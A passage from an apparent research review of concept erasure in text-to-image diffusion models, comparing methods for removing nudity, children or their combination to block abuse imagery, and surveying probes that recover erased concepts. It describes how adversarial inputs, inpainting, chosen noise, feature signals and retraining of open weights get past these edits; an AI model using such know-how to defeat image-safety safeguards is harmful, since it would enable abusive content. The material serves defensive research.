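*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes TaskVec, a method that edits the denoiser. It takes the change that fine-tuning made to each weight, multiplies it by a, and subtracts the result from the original weight. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, the edited weight is 1.7 when a = 1. The edited weights are the same for every prompt. The method's success depends on the assumption that moving the weights in the opposite direction has the opposite effect, which is only approximately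 true in a network with many interacting layers.

Gradient ascent needs examples of the concept, and task vectors need a model that is better at producing it. Ordinary developers could not lawfully use either method to erase CSAM itself. They would have to erase either sexual content or children as a concept, such as by erasing adult sexual content.

### Training against inputs that bring the concept back

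RECE solves equations to find some of the inputs that restore an erased concept. Adversarial training searches more broadly for such inputs as part of the defence.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. It searches for an input that makes the current model produce the erased concept, then changes the weights to stop that input from producing it. It repeats both steps as the model changes, training against the new inputs it finds.

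Combining this loop with ESD in the most direct way damaged the model. When the researchers erased nudity with ordinary ESD, searched-for prompts recovered it in 73% of cases, and the FID was 18.2. With adversarial training the success rate fell to 43%, but the FID rose to 26.5, which means noticeably worse pictures from harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

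loss = ESD loss for the input found + γ × average ‖new prediction − old prediction‖²

The new term penalises the edited model whenever its predictions for a set of ordinary prompts differ from the original model's. The penalty is averaged over those prompts, and γ sets its weight.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training worked better on the text encoder than on the denoiser. Several image models can share the resulting encoder without more training. In an open release, however, the defence protects only copies that keep the edited encoder, because the denoiser is unchanged.

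Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue in *STEREO* that repeated adversarial updates can miss "blind spots" among the possible embeddings and gradually reduce the quality of other images. Their defence first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that restore it, recording each one it finds. It then discards the damaged model, returns to the original, and erases all the recorded inputs in a single round of fine-tuning.

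The target for that last round extends the guidance formula to several prompts:

prediction = unconditional + Σⱼ ηⱼ × (conditionalⱼ − unconditional)

A positive η steers towards a prompt and a negative one steers away from it. STEREO uses a negative η for the inputs from the first stage and a positive η for an anchor, a harmless concept that should survive the edit. Srivatsan and colleagues say that this largely preserves the quality of other pictures, but *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO achieves its robustness by sacrificing image quality.

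AdvUnlearn and STEREO train models to resist attackers who choose the prompt or its embedding, but not attackers who change the model's weights beforehand, which anyone can do when the weights are open.

### Text encoders, paired images and newer architectures

Researchers have continued to look for a better place to make the edit. Lee and colleagues tested two edits confined to the first block of layers in a common text encoder, because earlier evidence indicated that this block determines many visual attributes. An existing closed-form method reduced nudity from 24.8% to 7.1% on a standard set of prompts. Pushing the block's output in random directions reduced nudity to 0.75% but lowered the CLIP score for ordinary prompts from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute the lower score to changes in the early layers, which hold basic features shared by many concepts.

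Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block but measures success at the last one, where the encoder has assembled those features into a complete meaning. It minimises

(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − k rₜ‖²

where hₜ is the last block's output for word-piece t, T is the number of word-pieces, k is a scaling factor, and rₜ is either a random direction or the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" in place of "Van Gogh". Lee and colleagues transferred the edited encoder to a newer image model without further training. As with AdvUnlearn, the method leaves the denoiser as it was.

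Other researchers now use pictures as well as words to specify what the edit should remove. In TICoE, a method by Li, Xiong and colleagues, a language model writes many descriptions of the concept. The method trains on random blends of the descriptions' embeddings, which cover more phrasings than a single name does. It also trains on reference pictures, which should help it separate the concept from things that look similar. For instance, a model edited to remove "gun" should still draw a camera.

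Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *VisualErase* and show the model exactly what each picture should become. To erase a painter's style, they pair each painting with a realistic version of the same scene. The program adds noise to the painting's latent:

noisy latent = α × painting + σ × noise

It then calculates which noise prediction would lead from this noisy latent to the realistic version:

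target = (noisy latent − α × realistic version) / σ

Suppose one latent value is 1.0 for the painting and 0.5 for the realistic version, the noise is 0.5, α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. The noisy latent is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 1.17. In ordinary training, the target would be the true noise, 0.5. The model learns to treat the painter's style as noise and remove it.

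VisualErase trains the denoiser towards this target with both the picture's caption and an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters because most earlier methods change how the model responds to particular words, which may leave the denoiser able to finish a picture of the concept without them. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic versions close to the original's. Like gradient ascent, VisualErase trains on pictures of the concept, so it has the same legal limit.

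Most erasure methods date from when denoisers used a design called a U-Net. Many newer models instead use transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and often process the prompt and picture together without separate cross-attention layers. They also tend to use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction to move the latent from noise towards a picture.

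*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) argues that ESD cannot work on one flow-matching model because the model's schedule for removing noise adapts to the input. This problem does not seem to apply to flow matching in general, since *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss that uses velocities instead of noise predictions. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE can be applied to any model with linear cross-attention projections. MACE does not work on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, because it relies on diffusion steps.

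In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 22 earlier methods for published tests or official code on two flow-matching models. Only six had either for at least one of the models. MACE, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO had neither. Their method, CeFlune, compares how each linear module responds to the concept's name and to an empty prompt, then trains the modules that respond most to the concept. U-Nets and transformers both commonly contain linear modules, so the method can work on both.

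### How researchers score an erased model

To measure whether an edit has worked, researchers generate pictures from prompts that name the concept and run a detector on them. The erasure rate is

erasure rate = 1 − (pictures in which the detector finds the concept / all pictures)

If a detector finds hats in 18 of 100 pictures, the erasure rate is 82%, so the result depends on the detector. Xiang and colleagues found that the nudity detector used for many published results often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, and they replaced it with a model that judges both images and text.

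Researchers usually use FID and CLIP scores on captions of everyday photographs to measure what the edit has preserved. The scores are comparable only within one study. Gong and colleagues calculated FID against the original model's own pictures and gave UCE a score of 1.8, whereas in Xiang and colleagues' test even the unedited model scores 14.0. Li, Xiong and colleagues object that everyday captions have little to do with the erased concept, so a model can score well even when the edit has damaged the most closely related concepts. They propose testing concepts of similar shape or context separately. UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, lets researchers erase one style or object and check the others.

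In one of the most recent comparisons, Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from the same older open model with nine methods, including their own, and used a classifier that chooses among 129 styles. The SPM method trains very small adapters.

| Method | Pictures in the erased style | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
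| SPM | 42% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| RECE | 18% | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| Concept ablation | 12% | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 13.8 | 26.5 |
| MACE | 4% | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| ESD | 2% | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0% | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

MACE has the best FID and the worst CLIP score, so its pictures look realistic as a group but match their prompts less well. STEREO has the worst FID, which supports the complaint in *SuMa*, although the loss is modest. VisualErase scores well overall, but its developers ran the comparison and tested only one artistic style.

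The first column covers only ordinary prompts for the style, and the same study recovered the style from most of the edited models by other means. Even for ordinary prompts, a score of 0% does not show that a model never produces the style. Every figure in the column is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 pictures per model. If each model was tested on 50 pictures, zero detections would rule out only success rates above about 6%.

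## Erasing explicit imagery, children or only their combination

Before choosing an erasure method, a developer has to decide whether to erase sexual content, children, or only pictures that show both. Completely removing either concept would prevent the combination, but the model would also lose the lawful pictures that need that concept. Erasing only the combination would sacrifice far fewer lawful pictures, but the model would keep everything it needs to draw each concept separately.

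Tests with ordinary prompts may not reveal this difference. Suppose a model draws dogs correctly 90% of the time and hats 90% of the time, and when it can draw both, it puts the hat on the dog 80% of the time. It then draws a dog in a hat in about 65% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). An edit that cuts its success with hats to 5% lowers that rate to 3.6%. An edit that leaves dogs and hats alone but cuts the joining step to 5% lowers it to about 4%. The two scores are almost the same, but only the second model still draws hats as well as before.

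### How erasure affects neighbouring concepts

The cost of each choice depends on how far the damage spreads beyond the target. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, map this damage as a graph. Each concept is a node, and the link from an erased concept e to another concept j has the weight

damage = success rate for j before erasing e − success rate for j afterwards

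They measured success by generating 500 pictures of each of 25 concepts and running a classifier on them. The concepts came in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After they erased "English springer", a breed of spaniel, the model produced no pictures of that breed, and its success with the other four breeds dropped sharply. Its success with the other groups hardly changed, except for oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the original model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

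Bui and colleagues then varied what the model learned to draw in place of the erased concept. Using a synonym did little damage to neighbouring concepts but also erased little. Using something unrelated, or an empty prompt, damaged neighbouring concepts more. The best replacement was a closely related concept, such as another breed of spaniel. Their method, AGE, searches for such replacements during training.

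Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid this damage entirely. They compare the activations that different concepts produce inside the denoiser and define κ as the share of a concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. They estimate κ at 0.81 for horses, which overlap with donkeys and foals, and at 0.27 for castles. Their theorem is

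γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, γ is the average shift in activations for all other concepts, and L is the most that a concept's probability can change when activations shift by one unit. Roughly, if a prompt used to produce the concept almost every time and now does so with probability at most ε, its activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so the edit moves them too. With ε = 0.1, the minimum damage is 0.73/L for horses and 0.24/L for castles, which is three times as much for horses if L is the same for both.

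Wang and colleagues also tested thirteen erasure methods, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbouring concepts. After erasure with STEREO, indirect prompts that did not name the concept recovered it 3.5% of the time, but the model scored 18.0 for preserving neighbours. With SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding during generation, the model scored 85.1 for preservation, but the concept returned 24.5% of the time. The theorem depends on assumptions about how smoothly a model responds to changes. The experiments covered categories of objects and animals, so they do not show how large the effect would be for children or sexual content.

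Researchers have found ways to reduce the damage. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) separate what is specific to a concept from what it shares with others. Let t be the direction in the cross-attention values that represents the concept, and let C measure how much a set of concepts worth keeping varies in each direction. Their method removes the direction

d = (C + γI)⁻¹ t

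where I is the identity matrix and γ is now a number that controls the trade-off. Suppose Snoopy has the direction (1, 1), where the first number represents a general cartoon look and the second represents Snoopy alone. If other cartoon characters vary by 3 in the first direction and 0 in the second, then with γ = 1 the method divides the first number by 4 and the second by 1. The result is (0.25, 1), so the edit mostly leaves the cartoon look alone.

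When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, the FID for pictures of Mickey Mouse was 4.4, compared with a published figure of 118 for MACE, and the CLIP score for Snoopy was slightly lower than with MACE. But their method intervenes during image generation and leaves the weights unchanged, so users of an open model can skip it.

### Erasing sexual content

Most erasure research on sexual material targets "nudity", which does not match the legal concept of sexual conduct. Erasing nudity would remove some lawful pictures that show no sexual conduct, such as life drawings, medical illustrations and pictures of breastfeeding, and might miss some illegal pictures that show sexual conduct with little nudity. Erasing all sexual content would still remove lawful adult material, some art and some sex education.

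Words are also a poor way to mark the boundary of a concept. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a model could produce nudity in response to words unrelated to it in meaning. As they used longer lists of words to erase the concept, the benefit soon levelled off and the quality of other pictures fell. The remaining failures resembled the original model's pictures of the concept much more closely than they resembled the word "nudity". They therefore added such pictures to the training signal and used the concept's name to pick out the relevant parts, so that the edit would not also target faces and backgrounds.

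Erasing nudity is most likely to damage faces and bodies, because pictures of nudity are almost always pictures of people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that some edited models fail to draw a person even when the prompt asks only for "a person". They generated pictures from harmless prompts and checked whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, matched each picture more closely with "person" than with 80 unrelated labels. Across several erased concepts, the scores agreed closely with human judgements (correlation 0.905). In pictures from models edited with STEREO, human raters could still find people, but the figures were barely recognisable.

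AGE also suppressed people in this test, although Bui and colleagues had designed it to protect neighbouring concepts. In their own experiments, erasing nudity did little harm to the 25 concepts they measured, but none of those was a kind of person. FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions can also miss this loss. Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, extracts a list of harmless concepts that appear alongside the target and trains the model to keep them.

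Erasing sexual content has a practical advantage, because researchers can often test the result on adult nudity instead of relying on a proxy.

### Erasing children

A model that cannot depict children could not illustrate a children's book, a school website or a vaccination leaflet, or draw most families. These are ordinary uses of a general-purpose model, and many more people probably depend on them than on explicit imagery. Losing them might be acceptable for a specialised model, such as one that designs furniture.

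"Child" is also a broad category, and current edits erase broad categories poorly. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that can no longer draw a car on request but still draws a jeep, because the edit did not link jeeps to cars. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests this systematically with a benchmark that checks whether an erased category returns when a prompt names one of its members or a variant, such as a coloured or large version.

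Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, collect results on this benchmark for UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn. The unedited model scored 91.7 for producing the category through such prompts, and the six edited models still scored between 81.3 and 84.3, even though the edits cut the score for drawing related concepts that should have survived from 92.2 to between 53.3 and 66.9. Dai and colleagues reduced the score for producing erased categories to 10.0 by looking up each word of a prompt in a dictionary of categories, but their method also works only during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

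Age adds a difficulty that cars do not have, because the law draws a line at the eighteenth birthday but a person's appearance does not change that day. A 17-year-old may look the same as a 19-year-old and very different from a baby, who is in the same legal category. If erasure mainly damages closely related concepts, as Bui and colleagues found, an edit strong enough to remove older teenagers would probably also damage young adults. A weaker edit would spare young adults but leave some teenagers in place. Redirecting children to adults might limit the harm to other concepts, since the best replacements in their experiments were closely related to the erased concept, but it would not settle which ages the model should erase.

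### Erasing only the combination

Erasing a combination is different from erasing several concepts at once. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) describes a method that removes both Picasso's style and cats from a model's pictures. Erasing the combination would remove only cats in Picasso's style, and the model should still be able to draw a cat in another style or a house in Picasso's. Papers that use the word "compositional" don't always mean erasing a combination. Dai and colleagues use it for removing one object from a prompt that names several, such as the car from "a yellow car and a green tree".

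A cautious developer could accept both sets of losses and erase both sexual content and children, so that the combination stays blocked if one edit fails. How well this would work is uncertain. Saha and colleagues found that when an edit removed a whole group of related concepts at once, models still drew objects resembling chairs and dining tables. Removing the concepts gradually worked better. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) groups related concepts under a broader one, but warns that suppression may be weaker when the concepts have little in common. Sexual content and children share no obvious broader category. *HOSE* (2026) argues that unrelated concepts should interfere less with each other during joint erasure, but its experiments mainly erase one concept at a time.

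Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, set out to block a combination while keeping its parts. They define the task as making a theme much less likely to appear while leaving the model almost equally capable of everything else. Their method, CoGFD, works in two stages:

1. A language model lists other combinations that express the same theme and breaks each one into its parts. A second language model checks the list. For "a child and flowers", the parts are "child" and "flowers".
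2. The developer fine-tunes the image model so that its noise predictions for the combinations move away from the original model's, while its predictions for the separate parts stay close.

The loss for the second stage is

loss = α × exp(−D_combination) + (1 − α) × exp(sum of D for the parts)

where D is the difference between the edited and original models' predictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Before training, every D is 0 and the loss is 1. With α = 0.5, an edit that moves the combination by 2 and the parts by a total of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.62. If it moves the parts by 1 instead, the loss rises to 1.43. Training therefore favours edits that change the combination and spare the parts.

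CoGFD calculates D only over the early steps of denoising, which determine a picture's main shapes. Nie and colleagues tested this choice on pairs of objects and painting styles. Editing the earliest quarter of the steps lowered the CLIP score for the combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, and the score for their parts from 31.4 to 29.8. Editing the last quarter lowered the combinations' score only to 31.0.

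In a larger test, they erased 100 pairs, such as a cat in a sketch style, one pair at a time. They trained each model until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in its pictures of the erased pair. Then they asked each model for the same object in other styles and for other objects in the same style. SalUn, one of the methods they compared, changes only the weights most closely linked to the target.

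| Method | Object recognised in other styles | Style recognised with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Concept ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

The older methods often blocked a pair by damaging one of its parts. SalUn mostly removed the style, Forget-Me-Not mostly removed the object, and ESD removed much of both. Similarly, after Saha and colleagues erased "green broccoli", the edited models could no longer draw a green handbag. CoGFD avoided most of this damage and had little effect on everyday pictures, raising the FID from 14.6 to 14.9.

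Nie and colleagues also tested whether the edit generalises beyond the combination it was trained on. For each of ten themes, including underage drinking and drunk driving, they trained on one combination and tested 99 others, generating five pictures for each. Human raters found fewer pictures of the unwanted theme after CoGFD than after any of the five other methods. This is encouraging evidence that one edit can cover different wordings of a theme, at least when users do not deliberately try to get around it.

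None of these studies tested erasure on the combination of children and sexual content. Nie and colleagues' themes come closest because several involve children, but none is sexual. The case for erasing only this combination therefore relies on indirect evidence.

The training itself could also be a legal problem. CoGFD repeatedly runs the denoiser with the unwanted combination as the prompt, so a developer using it against CSAM would have to prompt a model for illegal material. The program would not need to finish a picture, but it is unclear whether that would make the training legal, since even attempting to generate CSAM may be unlawful.

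Blocking only the combination may be reasonable for a closed model, but preserving the separate concepts is a weakness when the weights are open. CoGFD succeeds when the model still draws both concepts almost as well as before, so someone trying to undo the edit would only need to restore the link between them.

Erasing a whole concept does not entirely avoid this problem, because a concept can itself combine simpler ones. Nie and colleagues point out that a model with "Superman" erased might still draw a similar figure from a man, blue tights and a red cape. But a developer who erases a whole concept can try to remove more of its parts, whereas one who erases only a combination has to leave the parts in the model. Nie and colleagues did not test CoGFD against adversarial prompts or further training, so their results do not show how much effort it would take to recombine the parts.

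## Whether erased concepts leave the model or only its outputs

A model that no longer draws a dog when prompted for one may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may have kept the ability but stopped using it in response to the word "dog". The pictures from that prompt look the same either way. The difference might not matter for a closed model, as long as no customer finds another way to generate the concept. But someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model in ways its developer never planned for, and can use any ability the edit left behind.

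Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, explain why a model that no longer produces a concept may still contain it. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture from almost any input, including a random string of letters. If an edited model responds to the prompt "a dog" with a coherent picture of a field, this shows only that the prompt no longer produces dogs. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, use "conditional suppression" to describe an edit that blocks a concept under some conditions but leaves the model able to draw it.

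### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what an edit might do. In avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides image generation, so that the model is steered away from a concept it can still draw. In removal, the edit makes images of the concept improbable with or without a prompt. The prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer produce it and generates something similar instead.

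Bayes' rule separates the two. If x is a picture and c is the concept's name, then

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) × P(c | x)

where P(x) is the probability that the model produces x without any prompt, and P(c | x) is how strongly it associates x with the name. Avoidance lowers P(c | x) and removal lowers P(x). A test with ordinary prompts measures only the left-hand side, which is small if either factor is small.

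Take an imaginary model that draws a hat in 2% of its pictures when it has no prompt. Its association with the word "hat" is 0.98 for pictures that show one and 0.001 for pictures that do not. With the prompt "hat", the share of pictures that show a hat is

(0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 95%

An avoidance edit might cut the prompt's association with hat pictures from 0.98 to 0.00005. A removal edit might leave that association unchanged and cut the share of unprompted pictures that contain hats from 2% to one in a million. Either edit reduces the prompt's success rate to about 0.1%. But after the avoidance edit, the model still draws hats in 2% of unprompted pictures, and it will draw many more for anyone who finds an input it still associates with hats.

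In real edits, the two factors cannot be fully separated, because the same weights determine both. Researchers therefore use probes, which test for knowledge that a model holds but does not show under ordinary prompts. Probes can mislead, either by missing a concept that another probe would find or by giving the model information that the edit had removed.

### Other inputs that lead to the concept

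Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to an older open model. They erased ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn, and three artists' styles. One probe tests whether any input embedding, even one that matches no real word, still makes the edited model produce the concept. Another tests whether the edited model can finish a picture that the original model began.

The results below are for the ten objects. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier's first choice was the right object. The last column shows how well the edited model still drew concepts the edit did not target.

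| Method | Ordinary prompts | Input search | Finishing a half-formed picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| TaskVec | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts, but their recovery rates differ under the input search. The three with the highest rates, UCE, ESD-x and RECE, edit only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. We would expect this pattern if the methods taught the model to avoid the concept rather than removing it, since these edits leave the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

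Part of the difference could come from general damage, because a model that draws everything badly will also fail to draw an erased object, whatever input it receives. Dividing each recovery rate by the score for unrelated concepts gives a rough correction. The result is about 95% for UCE, 12% for STEREO and 1% for gradient ascent. The gap remains, so STEREO and gradient ascent did something more specific to the target than making the whole model worse.

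A second search, restricted to prompts, ranked the methods differently. RECE fell from 58.2% to 7.2%, which would make it look like one of the strongest methods, while gradient ascent rose from 0.6% to 6.5%. A developer who ran only one of the searches would have misjudged at least one method.

The input search is also imperfect evidence of stored knowledge. It relies on examples of the concept, and people use the same general technique to teach ordinary models about things they have never seen, so some of the recovered pictures may reflect what the examples supplied. The examples cannot explain all of the recovery, because the same search recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent. To measure their effect, researchers would need to run the search on a comparable model that had never learned the concept.

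### Visual context and changes to the drawing process

An edit that changes only how the model responds to text might fail when the model receives a visual hint. Lu and colleagues tested this with inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. The unedited model's completed pictures scored 77.7%, and those of the seven edited models scored 61.7% to 69.1%.

The visible part of each picture confounds these scores, so they can't establish on their own that every method failed. The missing part covered only about a fifth of each picture, and the classifier judged the whole picture. If most of a church is visible, the classifier may recognise a church whatever the model puts in the gap. Scoring the same pictures with the gap left blank would show how much of the 60-odd per cent came from the visible part.

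Lu and colleagues also calculated CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, TaskVec 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. This comparison is fairer, though a model might still extend the edges and colours around the gap without representing the object itself. Although TaskVec had resisted the input search, it filled in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. STEREO and gradient ascent produced little that made sense.

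The test with half-formed pictures has a similar problem, since the early steps of denoising settle a picture's main shapes. When the original model had done a tenth of the steps, the STEREO model finished the picture as the erased object 3.2% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original had done a fifth. The STEREO model may still have been able to draw the object, or the extra steps may have left less of it to draw.

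Comparing methods avoids some of this difficulty, because every edited model was given the same kind of start. With the longer start, the model edited with UCE produced the object in 62.1% of pictures, and the one edited with gradient ascent did so in 3.2%. The rates would have been close if the start alone had determined the result, so what remained in the edited weights must have made a large difference, at least between these two methods.

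Another probe adds extra randomness during generation while keeping the prompt and starting picture the same, to test whether the concept lies close to the path the edited model usually follows. The concept reappeared in 30.7% of tests for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, compared with 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. In some cases the probe recovered a church after both input searches had failed.

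The researchers kept the best of 24 pictures in each of these tests, so the rates are not comparable with those for single pictures. If each picture independently had a 1% chance of showing the concept, at least one of 24 would show it about 21% of the time (1 − 0.99^24). The probe's average scores could therefore reflect quite rare successes.

Lu and colleagues also give a proof sketch for this probe. If a region of the model's latent space still carries a weak trace of the concept, random noise can move the process into that region, so the probability of producing the concept is above zero. They assume that the trace survived the edit, which is the point in dispute, and they give no lower bound on the probability. The sketch explains how the probe could work, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

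The published version of the study adds a probe that steers generation with a separate classifier. Lu and colleagues report that it recovered traces of the erased concept even from models that had resisted the other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so here too some of the traces may have come from the probe rather than the model.

Other researchers have tested whether an edited model can reproduce an erased concept from chosen starting noise, with no text. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found many such starting points for every picture of an erased concept they tried. The likelihoods of these starting points overlapped with those for unrelated pictures, so they were not inputs that a model would never meet. The researchers suggest that erasing all information about a concept may be intractable. Weng (2026),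 in *M ErasureBench*, reports that under a test of this type, erased objects such as birds and trucks reappeared in more than half of cases for nearly all categories.

A very flexible model might be able to rebuild almost any picture from the right starting noise, even if it no longer contained the concept shown. Xiang and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Their text-free probe recovered Van Gogh's style from the unedited model in 76% of tests, from MACE in 72%, from AdvUnlearn in 68% and from STEREO in 46%. It never recovered the style from VisualErase, which should also have reproduced the painting if the starting noise had simply contained it.

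AdvUnlearn's result also fits its design. Its developers preferred to edit the text encoder, so a test that uses no text reaches the original, unedited denoiser.

### What the model draws instead

The two accounts predict different replacements for an erased concept. If erasure removes the concept, the prompt still guides the model towards it, so the model should repeatedly produce the same closely related concept. If the model instead avoids the concept, the prompt gives no useful guidance, so the replacements should vary as they do without a prompt.

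As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of each edit, they used CLIP to measure how far the average replacement image had moved from the original concept. With gradient ascent and TaskVec, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the model often converged on one consistent alternative. With both versions of ESD, the images changed abruptly and became more varied, and strengthening the edit further then made less difference.

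This probe gives the same result as the others for those four methods, but it cannot classify a method by itself. A developer who uses UCE can choose the replacement, so the edited model may consistently draw the sky instead of an airplane while still retaining the concept of an airplane. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent alternatives.

The researchers conclude from all the probes that most existing methods rely on avoidance rather than removal. The evidence that UCE and the two versions of ESD do this is strong, because several unrelated tests agree. RECE behaves like them on most tests. STEREO and TaskVec are harder to classify, since each resisted some probes and failed others. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal.

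### Restoring the original model's internal signals

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked inside the edited model for the point where the concept disappears. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model, then used the same list of features to describe both the original and the edited model.

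To find the features that respond to a concept, they compared prompts that were identical except for one word, such as "cat" and "dog". They then calculated how much of each feature's response survived the edit:

persistence = edited model's response / original model's response

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. If a feature responds to "cat" with 0.8 in the original model and 0.2 in the edited one, its persistence is 0.25. The audit selects features that respond strongly to the concept in the original model and weakly after the edit. It adds the original model's response on those features to the edited model's activations and checks whether the concept returns. The prompt and the weights stay the same.

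Every test had a control, because a large enough disturbance might produce many kinds of images. Shi and colleagues added the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered only if the targeted features scored at least 20 percentage points higher than the random ones and the difference passed a statistical test.

They tried six erasure methods on thirteen concepts, which gives 78 pairs of method and concept. In 11 of these, too few test cases met the entry conditions, one of which was that the edit had suppressed the concept under ordinary prompts. The results for the other 67 differed greatly by category:

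| Category | Pairs recovered | Average success rate | Rate with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 68% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 5% |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 1% |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 17% | 1% |

The rates come from one of two versions of the audit, which differ in how they choose where to intervene. The counts include any pair that either version recovered, which makes the audit look somewhat more powerful than either version was alone. One version recovered 37 pairs and the other 22.

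Adding the features of a different concept succeeded in 4% of tests on average, close to the 2% for random features. The edited models were therefore responding to information about the particular concept. Both failures among the objects were with ESD-u, the only one of the six methods that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. But the audit recovered five other concepts from models edited with ESD-u, so editing other layers was not reliable protection either.

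The low success rates for styles do not show that the edits removed those styles from the model. When Shi and colleagues added the original model's whole average response, instead of reducing it to a few features, the success rate rose from 24% to 37% for styles but fell from 68% to 20% for objects. Styles may be spread over more features than objects are, in which case a test that uses only a few features would tend to miss them.

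The main caveat, which applies to every category, is that SAE-Audit takes its information from the original model, so the return of a concept does not prove that the edited model still stored it. Shi and colleagues found that the added signal could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, which suggests that the signal carries much of the content. They leave open whether the edit weakened the concept without deleting it, the signal bypassed the edited layers, or the model built the concept from what the test supplied.

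All three explanations require that the rest of the network can turn the signal into a picture. That is a real finding about the edited model, but a weaker one than finding that the concept was there all along. Running the same test on a model that had never learned about cats would help separate the explanations. If the signal produced cats there too, recovery would be little evidence about whether erasure had removed the concept.

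Some of the pictures counted as successes were also poor. The detectors sometimes passed pictures that had cat fur but no cat, or painterly texture but not the requested still life. An automatic measure found that the pictures also stayed close to the prompted scene in 31 of the 40 recovered pairs. Three human raters examined a sample of the pictures made after cats were erased with UCE. Ten of the 20 pictures made with the real signal showed a recognisable cat and matched the scene in both respects the raters checked, compared with one of the 20 made with the random signal.

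Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they had seen some test results while still designing the audit. After they settled the design and ran it on new scenes, it recovered cats from the UCE model in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), while random features recovered none. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rate is far below the 76% of the first test and would not have met their threshold. On a newer model, with a different erasure method and a breed of spaniel as the concept, the real signal succeeded in 11 of 48 pictures and the random one in 8, a difference that chance could easily produce.

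### Stronger methods and their cost

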